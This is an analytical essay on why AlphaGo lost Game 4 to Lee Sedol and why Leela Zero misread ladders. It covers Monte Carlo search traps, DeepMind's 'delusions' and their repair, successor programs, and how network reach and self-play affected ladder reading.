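Researchers had described a related weakness before AlphaGo existed. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman asked whether Monte Carlo tree search, which had transformed computer Go, would also work in chess. They studied UCT, then the standard form of the method, which used no neural networks. In chess, UCT performed poorly even against a shallow minimax search, which examines moves to a fixed depth and assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply. A high-quality evaluation of chess positions did not close the gap.

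Their explanation involves traps. A player falls into a shallow trap by making a move that gives the opponent a forced win within a few moves. In a soft trap, the player ends up at a serious disadvantage but doesn't lose outright. Ramanujan and colleagues found soft traps throughout chess, even in grandmaster games.

Averaging playouts makes traps dangerous. Suppose a move allows 20 replies, and the player has a 90% chance of winning after 19 of them and no chance after the other. If the playouts are spread evenly, the move averages 85.5%. Minimax gives it 0%, because the opponent's best reply refutes it.

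UCT gradually sends more playouts to the strongest reply, so its average eventually falls towards the correct value, but this can take a very long time. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a 2007 proof by Coquelin and Munos that, in the worst case, the time required grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

Ramanujan and colleagues suggested that UCT performs differently in chess and Go mainly because the two games are structured differently. If so, Monte Carlo search should have the most trouble in Go when a position becomes like chess, with a long forced fight and a single correct reply. The centre of the board in Game 4 was such a position. AlphaGo's move at K10 looks like a soft trap, since it gave up the lead without losing at once, and AlphaGo's evaluation did not reflect the mistake until eight moves later.

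The comparison is imperfect because the punishment for K10 took longer to appear than in the short traps from the research, and AlphaGo did not spread its playouts evenly over the replies. Its policy network would have removed many traps, because a refutation with a prior of 1 in 100 gets its first playout after only 16 playouts in the example above. But a refutation with a very low prior can stay hidden for much longer than it would in an even search. Leela Zero later misread ladders for partly similar reasons.

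In apetresc's thread, one member argued that Monte Carlo search is not reading, because reading means following every interesting or unclear reply until the result is settled, whereas AlphaGo sampled some lines and left gaps. Another answered that humans do not read by this standard either. The disagreement is partly about a word, but the distinction matters for Game 4 because the hand-written ladder code did read in the first member's sense, while AlphaGo had nothing comparable for a fight like the one around L11.

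### The moves from 87

After the estimate dropped, AlphaGo kept choosing moves the same way, and nothing in that method favored a smaller loss. Mile Gu, an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, wrote in an explanation quoted by 9to5Google that when every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, AlphaGo turns to moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent replies at exactly the right point.

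Humans who are losing also take risks. A risky move makes sense if the opponent has a real chance of making a mistake, so the harm from such moves depends on how well the program estimates that chance. Suppose a quiet move leaves Black with a 30% chance of winning, while a threat leaves Black with 25% if White answers correctly and 90% if White does not. Lee would answer correctly, so the threat lowers Black's chance of winning by five percentage points.

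If White finds the answer in only 80% of the playouts, the threat averages 38%, and the program prefers it to the quiet move. It would keep preferring the threat until White found the answer in more than about 92% of the playouts. After Lee's reply Black is down to 25%, and the next threat can look attractive for the same reason. Finnsson and Björnsson studied such moves in artificial games in 2011 and called them optimistic moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* treats them as closely related to shallow traps.

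The timing of AlphaGo's resignation fits this account. AlphaGo played on for more than 90 moves after its estimated chance of winning fell sharply. If its 20% resignation threshold applied throughout, the estimate was still at least about 20% long after Lee had taken the lead. An estimate that relied on Lee making poor replies would have stayed too high, but so would one that was slow to reflect the position.

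Being behind was not enough by itself to make AlphaGo play badly. DeepMind reported that the version that played Lee gave the version that beat Fan Hui a handicap of three or four stones and still won more than half their games, so it could recover from starting well behind. These results are weak evidence of how it would have fared against a professional, because its opponent was an earlier version with many of the same weaknesses. A handicap game also leaves most of the board open, so ordinary good moves can gradually win back the deficit. In Game 4 AlphaGo fell behind late, after its position in the centre had collapsed, and had fewer chances to recover this way.

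#### Moves that threw away threats for nothing

Gu's explanation does not fit every bad move. Black 97, at C4, threatened to play C5 next, which would have linked it to the black stone at C6 and driven between White's stones at B4 and D4. White's answer at C5 was obvious, so a network trained on human moves should have given it a high prior, and the search should have found it within a few playouts.

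Some had suggested that AlphaGo was playing moves that would have raised its chances against a copy of itself. Players made a similar objection here, that using up one's own ko threats does not help against any opponent. Their examples, P14 and O11, are weak evidence because AlphaGo played them at moves 175 and 177, just before it resigned, when it had little left to lose.

The moves on the right side from move 87 are better evidence. After Black 89 at R9, White cut off the black stone at P8, which had been pressing on an important white group from below. After Black 93 at S9, White captured that stone. AlphaGo was adding stones to a group it could not save while White removed this pressure.

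Part of the reason may be that some wasteful moves did not appear to lose points. Under Chinese rules, a stone that dies in the opponent's territory does not change the score if the opponent spends a move answering it. The exchange of C4 for C5 removed possibilities for Black in the corner but did not directly lose points. A lost ko threat matters only if a ko arises, perhaps 50 moves later, which is beyond the usual depth of the search. AlphaGo could therefore rate such an exchange as equal to a useful quiet move, and a small error in the averages would then determine which one it played.

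What chess programmers call the horizon effect may also have contributed. When a search looks only a limited number of moves ahead, an exchange that delays a capture can push it beyond the point where the search stops. White's move at P9 had put the four sacrificed stones in atari, and Q9 gave them another liberty. The horizon effect fits Q9, R9, S9 and T9 well, and it could also explain C4, because forcing an answer anywhere on the board delays the capture. Gu's explanation works better for moves that make a real threat with an unexpected answer. All of these causes could have operated in the same game.

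Lee's shortage of time improved AlphaGo's chances, but the program had no way to exploit it deliberately. *Lee Sedol wins game 4, humanity may not yet be complete toast*, a post on the math-fun mailing list, estimates Lee's lead at a small but clear two to five points and reports that AlphaGo had used only an hour by then. A top human would have complicated the game and tried to give Lee a problem he couldn't solve in the minute he had for each move. The published inputs to AlphaGo's networks included nothing about the opponent's clock, so a problem that takes a human ten minutes to solve had no special value for the program.

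### DeepMind's diagnosis

DeepMind knew before the match that AlphaGo had lapses of this kind and called them delusions. Silver, the lead researcher, later described a delusion as a hole in the program's knowledge that persists for tens of moves. The team had found delusions in about one game in five. AlphaGo seemed far stronger than any human in games without a delusion, but weaker in games with one. Silver said he had predicted a 4–1 result for this reason.

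His prediction was reasonable given those figures. If each game has an independent 20% chance of containing a delusion, the chance of at least one in five games is 67%, and the chance of exactly one is 41%. Silver gave this account years after the match. The rate from DeepMind's own test games also may not have applied to games against Lee, who was looking for weaknesses.

Silver was more cautious on the day of Game 4. According to beSUCCESS, he said that AlphaGo improves through self-play, so it is "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". He added that a strong player might be able to push the program into one, and that internal tests alone do not easily reveal them. The two statements are compatible, because the team could know roughly how often delusions occurred without knowing which positions would cause them.

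The team also could not reliably recognise a delusion during a game. In Game 5 the developers were convinced that AlphaGo was having another one and that its high estimate was wrong. Silver said they realised only in the last few moves that the program was winning.

Silver attributed AlphaGo's errors to the human games it started from, the nature of the search and the algorithm itself. His explanation allows for both a bad evaluation and a search that failed to correct it, but doesn't indicate which mattered more. According to O'Reilly, Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, said at a Dutch university in June 2016 that the team had patched the weakness from Game 4. The repaired program answered move 78 correctly. That shows the team could fix a known position, which is much easier than finding other positions the program would misplay.

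Silver looked to more learning by trial and error for a general remedy. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, he said that the team had collected 100 positions that caused delusions. AlphaZero, a successor that learned without human games, eventually judged all 100 correctly without extra training on them. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. This suggests that the errors arose because the positions were hard for the method to learn, not by accident in a single training run.

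Testing the newer program on a collection of known delusions cannot show whether it has different ones. Silver has acknowledged that correcting one error can lead to another, but argues that self-play still progresses towards the best possible play. The guarantee he cited for this applies to a program with enough capacity, such as one that could store every position separately in a huge table. Go has far too many positions for such a table, so a neural network has to generalise from those it has seen, and the guarantee does not rule out persistent blind spots.

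American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) reports that DeepMind released commentaries on all five games that September, including assessments that AlphaGo made during play. To distinguish between the possible causes of the error at K10, researchers would also need the priors for moves such as L10, K12 and G10, and separate figures from the value network and the fast simulations. DeepMind never released the program that played Lee, so outside researchers cannot get this data by running it on the position after move 78.

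## 2016 to 2017: what observers concluded, and AlphaGo's unbeaten successors

People outside DeepMind had to interpret Game 4 from the moves and a handful of win estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made the most detailed attempt in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016). He wrote his main argument after Game 2, posted it while AlphaGo was winning Game 3, and had to revise it within days, adding notes after Game 4.

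### What people made of the loss

In the first two games, professionals had initially thought the position favoured Lee, and later judged that the game had shifted towards AlphaGo. Yudkowsky suspected that there had been no such shift. Because AlphaGo's play did not take the margin of victory into account, its lead did not have to appear as territory, and Lee could have been losing ground throughout, through small errors that no human could see.

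If so, Yudkowsky argued, a human who prefers move X to AlphaGo's move Y should conclude that X is worse than it looks, or that Y is better, rather than that AlphaGo has made a mistake. He compared spotting AlphaGo's errors to finding a profitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye. The argument doesn't require perfect play, because share prices are often wrong too, but an ordinary person can't tell in which direction. Yudkowsky calls this property instrumental efficiency and thought chess programs had reached it years earlier. People used to explain a chess program's moves by its habits, such as moving its queen too often, but those explanations stopped working as the programs improved.

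Game 4 was a counterexample, because professionals found a better move than AlphaGo's within a day. Yudkowsky accepted that the loss had at least partly invalidated his argument. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". Most of its moves that looked stupid were too clever for humans to follow, and a few really were stupid. He also introduced the term "Kasparov Window" for machine play that is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a human to learn to understand it, exploit it and sometimes beat it. (The name presumably refers to Garry Kasparov, who beat Deep Blue in 1996, the year before he lost to it.)

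Yudkowsky said this window might be wider than he had thought. During Game 1 he had tweeted that a 3–2 result would surprise him most, because human players cover a small part of the range of possible strengths and a program was unlikely to land in that part. The 4–1 score agreed with his prediction, but the way AlphaGo lost Game 4 did not fit his reasoning, because a program can be far above the human range on average and still fall below it in particular positions.

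His original argument still has some force. Anyone who distrusted every odd move by AlphaGo would have been wrong about move 37 of Game 2, and DeepMind's team was wrong in Game 5, when it mistook a sound estimate for another delusion. A human's suspicion was some evidence of an error, but not strong evidence.

Lee had been more confident than that after losing the first three games, when he said AlphaGo "clearly has weaknesses" (Korea Times, 2016). Song Taegon, a 9 dan who commentated in Korean, thought after Game 4 that Lee could now read the program better, and according to beSUCCESS he expected a much closer fifth game. If Song was right, Lee was learning the program's habits from one game to the next, as the Kasparov Window describes. But the evidence is thin. Lee won once, with a move he chose because he could find no other, and by his own later account he played Game 5 normally. Nobody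 showed in 2016 that a player could repeat the upset at will.

Lee later put the win down to luck, and the score alone cannot rule that out. After Game 2, a reader of the discussion forum LessWrong calculated in the thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* that Lee had a 5% chance of winning the match. The reader assumed that every value of Lee's chance of winning a game, from 0 to 1, was equally likely, then updated on his two losses. Under the same assumption, Lee had a 30% chance of winning exactly one of the three remaining games, so a single win needed no special explanation. The final score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with Lee having anywhere from a 0.5% to a 72% chance of winning each game.

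The evidence for a defect comes from the moves and from DeepMind's test games, about one in five of which contained a delusion. The two explanations are compatible, since AlphaGo could have had a real defect and Lee could have been lucky to encounter it in one of their five games.

News reports mostly treated the loss as a problem DeepMind would fix. AP's *Human Go champion scores 1st win over machine after finding weaknesses* (2016) called it a reminder that the program had room for improvement. According to Fortune's *Korean player beats AlphaGo* (2016), Hassabis told reporters that the loss was a valuable learning tool and would help identify weaknesses.

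Finding more weaknesses would be harder because, as Silver had said, internal tests do not easily reveal them. WGBH reports that the programmers told reporters they were not good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves. Fan Hui joined them after his own defeat and, according to a commenter in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, played many games against the program as it improved. But Fan had lost 5–0 to a much weaker version, and a tester who expects to lose can rarely push a program into a position where a weakness would make it lose.

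### How DeepMind repaired the weakness

Aja Huang's lecture at Leiden University on 29 June 2016 gave the first account of the repair. A forum member who had watched the recording copied out the slide on Game 4 in the thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016). The slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. One was a horizon effect, with the right answer too deep in the search tree, and the other was a weak value network, because the training set contained too few similar positions. The question marks suggest that DeepMind had not settled on either explanation.

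As far as the forum member could tell, DeepMind had fixed the problem mostly by training the program more. Someone in the audience asked how many similar weaknesses remained, and the member recorded the question but no answer.

Hassabis described a more deliberate method in a lecture in Cambridge in March 2017. Uberdude, a forum member who attended, reported in *Exploring the Frontiers of Knowledge (Demis Hassabis)* that after the Lee match DeepMind had built an "anti-AlphaGo" to choose moves that AlphaGo did not explore, so that training would fill in the gaps. Uberdude did not know whether this had corrected the reply to move 78.

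Another member saw a resemblance to the 2016 paper, in which DeepMind inserted a single random move into each self-play game used to train the value network. A random move produces unfamiliar positions, but in the middle of a game it has less than a 1% chance of being the one good surprising move on the board, and a sequence like Lee's also needs several exact moves after it. An opponent that looks for good but neglected moves should find such sequences far more often.

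In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in October 2017, Silver wrote that the team "never guided AlphaGo to address specific weaknesses" and relied on learning methods that let the program correct itself. This can be reconciled with the use of an anti-AlphaGo if "specific" means particular positions, since an anti-AlphaGo searches for neglected moves in general and not for the wedge at L11. Silver also wrote that the team had been tempted to add more human knowledge of Go to deal with the delusions, but finally eliminated them by using less human knowledge and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves from the results of its own play.

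This approach led to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. *David Silver on AlphaGo and AlphaZero (AI podcast)* (Hsu, 2020), a summary of a later interview with Silver, describes the new method as partly a way to eliminate the holes, although DeepMind also wanted to find out whether a program could learn the game from nothing.

### Sixty wins, Ke Jie and AlphaGo Zero

Around New Year 2017, an unknown player using the names Magist and Master won 60 fast online games in a row against top professionals, including Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player at the time. DeepMind then revealed that the player was a new version of AlphaGo, which it later called AlphaGo Master.

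Master played Ke again in May 2017, in a three-game match in Wuzhen, China, with three hours for each side. It won the first game by half a point. About an hour into the second, Hassabis wrote that Ke was playing perfectly by AlphaGo's evaluation, but Ke resigned after move 155. Ke also resigned the third game. Master also beat a team of five Chinese world champions who consulted each other on every move.

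Okun, reporting from Wuzhen for the American Go E-Journal, wrote that DeepMind had trained both of Master's networks on self-play games by earlier versions, because those games were now the best data available. Master used a tenth as much computation as the version that played Lee and could give that version a three-stone handicap. Silver warned that such handicaps between programs do not necessarily carry over to humans. Professionals suggested that one reason is that AlphaGo tends to play slackly when ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may let its opponent catch up.

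AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. Silver and colleagues report that after three days of training it won all 100 games it played against the version that had faced Lee, under the time limits of the Seoul match. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11.

These results seemed to show that Go, like chess in Yudkowsky's view, had passed the point at which a human could usefully criticise the program's moves. A participant in Silver's Reddit session challenged this, citing reviews of AlphaGo's self-play games in which Redmond had pointed out moves that no professional would play. Silver replied that such moves were bad only for a player who wants to maximise the score, and asked whether a move that gains fewer points but leads to a sure win is really bad.

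Another participant replied that Master would sometimes give up a point for nothing, for example by making a second eye with a stone inside its own territory when a stone on the boundary would have done the same job. If the two moves are equally safe, giving up the point makes sense only if the program's analysis cannot be wrong. If it might be wrong, the extra point protects against an oversight elsewhere on the board at no added risk. Silver's defence therefore works only when the win estimate is right, which it was not in the middle of Game 4.

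### Whether the window had closed

An unbroken run of wins puts an upper limit on a program's plausible loss rate. If the program loses each game with probability *p*, it wins *n* games in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%.

| Program | Record | Opponents | Highest compatible loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 | Professionals, in fast online games | 4.9% |
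| AlphaGo Master | 3–0 | Ke Jie, with three hours per side | 63% |
| AlphaGo Zero | 100–0 | The AlphaGo that played Lee | 3.0% |

The 60 wins are good evidence that DeepMind had made real progress. A program that still lost one game in five would have had about one chance in 650,000 of winning 60 in a row. The three games against Ke add little to that evidence by number, and matter mainly because they were slow. A human with three hours is more likely to find a move like move 78 than one with seconds for each move.

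But the calculation assumes that every game is an independent draw with the same chance of a loss, which is reasonable only for opponents who play normally. Suppose that a program has a blind spot that ordinary play reaches in one game in 200. The program then has a 74% chance of playing 60 games without reaching it. An opponent who can play unlimited games will find it after about 200 on average, or sooner if they are looking for it. They can then aim for the same kind of position in every game. If they reach it in half their games, the program will lose about half its games to them, even though professionals could not beat it.

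None of Master's opponents could work like this. Each played it a few times, at speed, without knowing what it was. Ke knew what he was playing but had only three games. The 100–0 result is even weaker evidence of how a human learner would do, because the AlphaGo that played Lee could not learn between games and approached the hundredth just as it had the first.

Silver also pointed out, when asked about handicaps, that a program trained by self-play is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. This applies less to AlphaGo Zero, which learned from scratch and had never trained against the version it beat. Still, both programs came from the same laboratory and chose their moves by a similar search, so a test between them could miss an error they shared.

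An unbeaten run against humans reveals little about a program's remaining errors. Master won every game it played against professionals and then lost 89 out of 100 to AlphaGo Zero. In *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, Doggers quotes Silver's prediction that AlphaZero, the more general successor, would lose 100–0 to a program using the same method with more computing power, that this program would lose 100–0 to a later one, and so on for at least the rest of his life. If he is right, each of these programs makes mistakes that a better player can punish. That doesn't mean a human could learn to punish them, and in chess no human has managed it for years.

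Thomas Anthony, who had developed a method similar to AlphaGo Zero's, joined Silver's Reddit session and gave a theoretical reason why learning from a tree search should leave few weaknesses for opponents to exploit. To lead the program into unfamiliar positions, an opponent must usually play some moves to which the search has already found strong replies. By the time the position is unfamiliar, the program should be far ahead.

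This depends on the search examining every plausible move, and the policy network largely determines which moves count as plausible. AlphaGo's policy network probably assigned Lee's wedge a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Another participant asked whether two players using the same network would have the same blind spots. If so, neither would exploit the other's errors, and self-play would seldom correct them.

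To guard against this, DeepMind added random noise during self-play to AlphaGo Zero's priors for the move it was about to choose, so the program sometimes tried moves that its network had almost ruled out. The noise did not affect later moves in the search tree, so a plan that needed several unlikely moves in a row would come up only if the noise happened to favour the right move on several turns. Silver wrote that perfect play is out of reach, "so there will always be weaknesses".

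JueYi, a program from the Chinese company Tencent that followed the design in DeepMind's 2016 paper, still had an obvious blind spot. According to a participant in the same session, in perhaps one game in ten against top professionals it ignored a large capturing race and lost a huge group. In a capturing race, two groups that cannot otherwise live try to capture each other, and the one with more liberties usually wins. The participant suspected that the problem came from the input planes, which count liberties only up to "eight or more". A race between a group with ten liberties and one with twelve would then look the same whichever side was ahead.

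The participant had not seen Master make this mistake in its 60 games. If Master made it as often as JueYi did, the chance of avoiding it in all 60 would be less than 1 in 500, so either Master handled these races better or its opponents gave it fewer of them. The second explanation is hard to rule out, because professionals who did not know what they were facing had no particular reason to aim for such races.

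Outsiders could not settle the matter by experiment, because they could not set up positions for AlphaGo or try the same plan against it many times with small changes. DeepMind retired the program after the match with Ke and published 50 of its self-play games, which let players study its style but not test its replies. Asked about releasing the code, Silver called it "a prohibitively intricate codebase". Researchers first ran experiments of this kind on a large scale against a superhuman Go program in 2022, when they attacked KataGo, a later engine that anyone could download, and found ways to beat it repeatedly.

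## 2017 to 2018: why Leela Zero misread ladders

AlphaGo Zero had none of the help with ladders that earlier versions of AlphaGo received. DeepMind dropped the 48 input planes, including the two in which hand-written code recorded how each ladder would end, and gave the network 17 simpler ones. Eight show the player's own stones over the last eight positions, eight show the opponent's, and one shows which colour is to play. DeepMind also dropped the fast simulations, which had played positions out to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore had to recognise a ladder's outcome from the stones, or its search had to reach that outcome one playout at a time.

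In self-play the program ran 1,600 playouts before each move, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the share of playouts each candidate move had received and the eventual winner of the game. Over three days and 4.9 million games, the program learned ko, capturing races and many of the corner sequences that professionals use. It understood ladders only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues because humans learn them early. Their paper does not measure how well the finished program read ladders.

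### An open copy of AlphaGo Zero

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had written the chess engine Sjeng and the Go engine Leela, rebuilt AlphaGo Zero's network within days of the announcement and timed it on a high-end graphics card. The card took 9.3 seconds to run 1,600 playouts, compared with 0.4 seconds on DeepMind's hardware. Pascutto calculated in *Zero performance* (2017) that one such card would need 1,700 years to play the 29 million games used to train the strongest AlphaGo Zero, at about 200 moves per game. He hoped that ten volunteers, or 80 with luck, might share the work, which would still take between 20 and 170 years.

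Other programmers on the mailing list suggested starting with a smaller network. Pascutto agreed, and pointed out that a small network's games could later be used to train a larger one. He released the code for Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, and volunteers' computers began generating games on 10 November. SHINE's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul* reports that about 500 people connected on a typical day. Pascutto estimated that the project was still several hundred times slower than DeepMind.

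Leela Zero's first network had one block with 8 planes per layer. The project had reached 5 blocks of 64 planes by early January 2018 and moved to 6 blocks of 128 later that month. Networks of 15, 20 and finally 40 blocks followed. The last had 256 planes, which made it about the size of the largest AlphaGo Zero. Apart from size, the design was nearly identical to DeepMind's. Leela Zero's documentation describes one added input plane, which corrects a slight imbalance that made the edge of the board easier to detect for Black than for White.

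Leela Zero improved quickly. In early January a member of the Life in 19x19 forum reported that it ranked as a 4-dan amateur on Fox, a Chinese server, after more than 200 games against humans. Two weeks later, Uberdude estimated that it was closer to 1 dan. By spring it had beaten strong Chinese professionals. Facebook AI Research (2018) described the 25 April version as the strongest publicly available program. In the European Go Federation's *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), an interview published in May, Pascutto said he was sure Leela Zero had surpassed humans altogether.

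### Ladder failures in games

*Leela Zero Stuck*, a forum thread from January 2018, contains some of the earliest examples of Leela Zero misreading ladders. One member posted a game between two versions of the network as evidence that the program could handle long ladders. At move 51, one version played what looked like a ladder breaker, but a 5-dan player replied that the stone did not break the ladder. Uberdude thought the networks had learned what a ladder breaker usually looks like, a stone placed against another on the ladder's diagonal, but did not read whether it worked.

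On 9 January Uberdude posted a game from the Online Go Server (OGS) in which Leela Zero had trouble with a ladder against a human. This was a more serious sign than the first game, because when two copies of a network misread the same ladder, either may benefit, but a human who can read it will play it out only when it favours them.

Leela Zero still misread ladders after it moved to larger networks. In July 2018 a member called chut wrote in MikeKyle's thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness* that it was very easy to lead Leela Zero into a bad ladder through a common corner sequence that starts with a 3-3 invasion. If so, opponents could exploit the weakness deliberately, but chut posted no games to show how often the sequence worked. A player in OGS's *Leela Zero progress thread* wrote that Leela Zero was mostly superhuman but that ladders still sometimes ruined its games, even with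 a 40-block network.

Leela Zero's trouble with ladders came partly from a deliberate choice. Pascutto told SHINE that he had excluded human knowledge so that Go players could see where the program's choices matched those of the best humans. He accepted that gaps in its knowledge would be more pronounced as a result. Programmers could have given the network ladder results as an input, as the first AlphaGo did and later engines did. But his choice explains only why nobody had patched the weakness, not why a program that had taught itself nearly everything else about Go had so much trouble with ladders.

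### Distance

As in AlphaGo's network, each convolution layer carries information only a short way. Leela Zero's pattern detectors cover 3 by 3 points, so every layer extends a point's view by one line, and diagonal steps count the same as straight ones. There is one such layer at the input and two in each block, so a network with *b* blocks reaches

1 + 2*b* lines

A network with five blocks reaches 11 lines, and one with six reaches 13. Players often start a game on the star points, which lie on the fourth line in each corner. Diagonally opposite star points are 12 lines apart, so the five-block network fell one line short of connecting them. Opposite corners of the board are 18 lines apart, so a network needs nine blocks, with a reach of 19, to connect them.

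People following the project disagreed about how much this mattered. When someone asked on GitHub, which hosts Leela Zero's code, whether a five-block network could look only five stones away, Pascutto answered that it reached much further. Information from two points up to 22 lines apart can travel 11 lines each and meet in the middle, where the network can compare them. The output layers also combine information from the whole board, so in principle a stone anywhere can affect the prior of any move.

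However, the output layers receive far fewer numbers than the last block produces. In the five-block network, that block produces 64 numbers for each point, or 23,104 in all, while the layer that produces the priors receives only two for each point, or 722. The forum member lightvector (David Wu, who later wrote KataGo) did not expect much information about ladders to reach the output layers.

Reach is also only an upper limit, because besides carrying a signal, the network must detect that a chase is possible, follow the right diagonal, and identify the stone the chase will meet first. The stones that matter lie in a diagonal band six points wide, which a human can simply look along. The forum member moha thought a network could learn an equivalent rule, such as "the nearest stone on this diagonal is white, and it is closer than the black stone on the next one". But computing it would take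 several layers, which could then no longer be used just to extend the reach. In the match game with the false ladder breaker, the ladder was only about eight lines long.

The chased group causes a similar difficulty because it grows into a long chain, and the network must combine information from the whole chain to determine whether it has one liberty or two. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero, pointed to positions in which the program could not detect that a large group was in atari.

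The *GoNN* experiments, which lightvector began in December 2017, give some evidence on how far distance explains the failures. His networks easily learned ladders when he trained them to mark the stones that a ladder would capture. Three or four blocks were enough for ladders of about ten spaces, close to the limit of what they could reach. Near that limit, the networks became less certain, giving a working ladder a probability of only 70% where they would otherwise give more than 95%. Unlike Leela Zero's, his networks also received liberties as an input.

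When lightvector trained similar networks to predict human moves, they did not learn to read ladders. He then added a special block that carried information along whole diagonals, far beyond their normal reach. The block greatly improved networks trained directly on ladders, but the networks that predicted moves still failed to learn them. Strong players seldom start a ladder that doesn't work, so a network can mostly predict the next move from the presence of a ladder, and checking the far end of the diagonal would improve its predictions little.

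A small network can learn to read a ladder within its reach, but greater reach does not help if nothing in the training pushes the network to learn ladders. lightvector cautioned that self-play might differ from human games. Reports of failures with 40 blocks suggest that reach was not the only problem in self-play either, since those networks reach 81 lines and opposite edges of the board are only 18 lines apart.

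### Length

When the network doesn't recognise how a ladder will end, the search has to play it out move by move. A ladder advances one diagonal line every four moves, so one that crosses 15 lines takes 60 moves. Facebook AI Research (2019), which built ELF OpenGo, argued that a probabilistic search is badly suited to this because it is unlikely to choose every correct move in a long sequence, even if each one has a high probability. If that probability is 0.95, the chance of choosing 60 correct moves in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, and if it is 0.99, the chance is about 55%.

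Taken literally, this calculation describes a program that picks each move at random. The tree search does not, and it keeps the positions already in the tree, so a playout that leaves the ladder does not force the next one to start again from the beginning.

But the priors still determine how many playouts leave the ladder along the way. Suppose each position in a 60-move ladder offers one alternative move, which has the rest of the prior probability, and both moves have the same average result. The search formula then divides the playouts roughly in proportion to the priors, and working backwards one move at a time gives the number needed to reach the end for the first time.

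| Prior of each correct move | Chance of choosing all 60 at random | Playouts before the search reaches the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 55% | 61 |
| 0.95 | 5% | About 240 |
| 0.90 | 0.2% | About 3,100 |

At a prior of 0.99, the search almost never leaves the ladder and needs only one playout for the starting position and one for each of the 60 moves. At 0.90, it leaves the ladder more often, and 1,600 playouts are not enough. The random calculation therefore exaggerates the difficulty at high priors, but it correctly shows that the effects of slightly lower priors add up over a long sequence.

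Real priors were probably less favourable than those in the table, at least at the start of a ladder. A chased player should run if the ladder fails and give up the stone if it works. In the forum thread *Confirmation bias in neural nets?*, moha pointed out that training adjusts the priors towards the moves that the search preferred, so a network should not give every ladder move a high prior whether the ladder works or not. A network that could not tell working ladders from failing ones, and had learned from equal numbers of each, would give running a prior of about 0.5. If all 30 of the chased side's moves had that prior, the chance of choosing them all would be about one in a billion. In practice the prior probably rises during the chase, since a player who has already run several times has usually judged that the ladder fails.

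The search can stop before the end of a ladder if the network recognises the ladder breaker from a distance. In a 15-line ladder, if the network reliably recognises the breaker from 11 lines away, the search has to cover only the first 4 lines, which is 16 moves. If the network recognises it only from 5 lines away, the search has to cover 40 moves. This is why a program that always misreads a ladder can usually get it right after a modest improvement in the network.

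### Low priors

A ladder's length matters most when the search follows it and runs out of playouts. The search may also barely explore the ladder because the network gives its first move a low prior. If two moves have the same average result and one has a prior of 2%, that move gets about 32 of the 1,600 playouts. Each playout adds one position, so the search can go at most about 32 moves deep after that move and can't finish reading a 60-move ladder, even if the later moves are obvious. If the move also has a worse average result than the alternatives, it gets even fewer playouts.

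A mistake by the network can keep the search from correcting it. Suppose the network wrongly treats a stone as dead because it does not connect the ladder with a breaker on the far side of the board. Running with the stone then gets a low prior and a poor evaluation, so the search barely explores the one line that would reveal the mistake.

Reaching the end of the ladder does not correct the estimate immediately either, because the search averages the values from all its playouts. Suppose that 60 playouts inside the ladder each return +0.4, because the network fails to predict the loss, and that the next 20 reach positions near the end and return −0.9. The average is still 0.075, equal to a 54% chance of winning, although the player is about to lose a huge group.

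The ladder may also begin several moves into a variation. *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread that tested Leela Zero on a ladder position, notes that such a ladder may not get enough playouts for the program to see its outcome. A program can therefore read a ladder correctly when it is on the board and still play into the same ladder from a few moves earlier.

Making the search try unlikely moves more often does not solve the ladder problem. Uberdude pointed out that programs overlook moves because they explore too little, while reading a ladder requires following one line deeply and ignoring everything else. A larger exploration constant would make a surprise such as Lee's wedge easier to find, but it would also divert more playouts from each step of a ladder.

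### Self-play

None of these problems would have lasted if they had kept leading to losses in the training games. Bill Spight, another forum member, suggested in *Leela Zero Stuck* that they didn't because both sides had the same blind spot. A participant in Silver's Reddit session had raised the same worry about AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero's training method, which Leela Zero copied, can correct an error in two ways. The search can find a better move than the network proposed, which changes the training target for the priors, or the game can end differently from what the network predicted, which changes the target for the evaluation. The first requires the search to read the ladder, which low priors and long sequences often prevent. The second requires the players to play the ladder out, or at least to suffer the consequences of misjudging it.

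If both sides wrongly evaluate a ladder as working, the chased side abandons the stone and plays elsewhere. The result of the game is then very weak evidence of whether the stone could have escaped. If both sides wrongly evaluate the ladder as failing, the attacker never starts it. In either case the ladder isn't played out, so the training data remains consistent with the error.

Randomness in self-play helps only a little. Besides adding noise to the priors, DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero choose the first 30 moves of each game at random, in proportion to their playouts. Leela Zero did much the same. The multiplication above applies literally to these moves. A ladder that begins at move 11 has 20 moves within the random phase. If the correct move gets 95% of the playouts each time, both sides follow the ladder through all 20 in only 36% of games. Abandoning a ladder halfway is usually a disaster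 for one side, so the network can learn the wrong lesson from the games where that happens.

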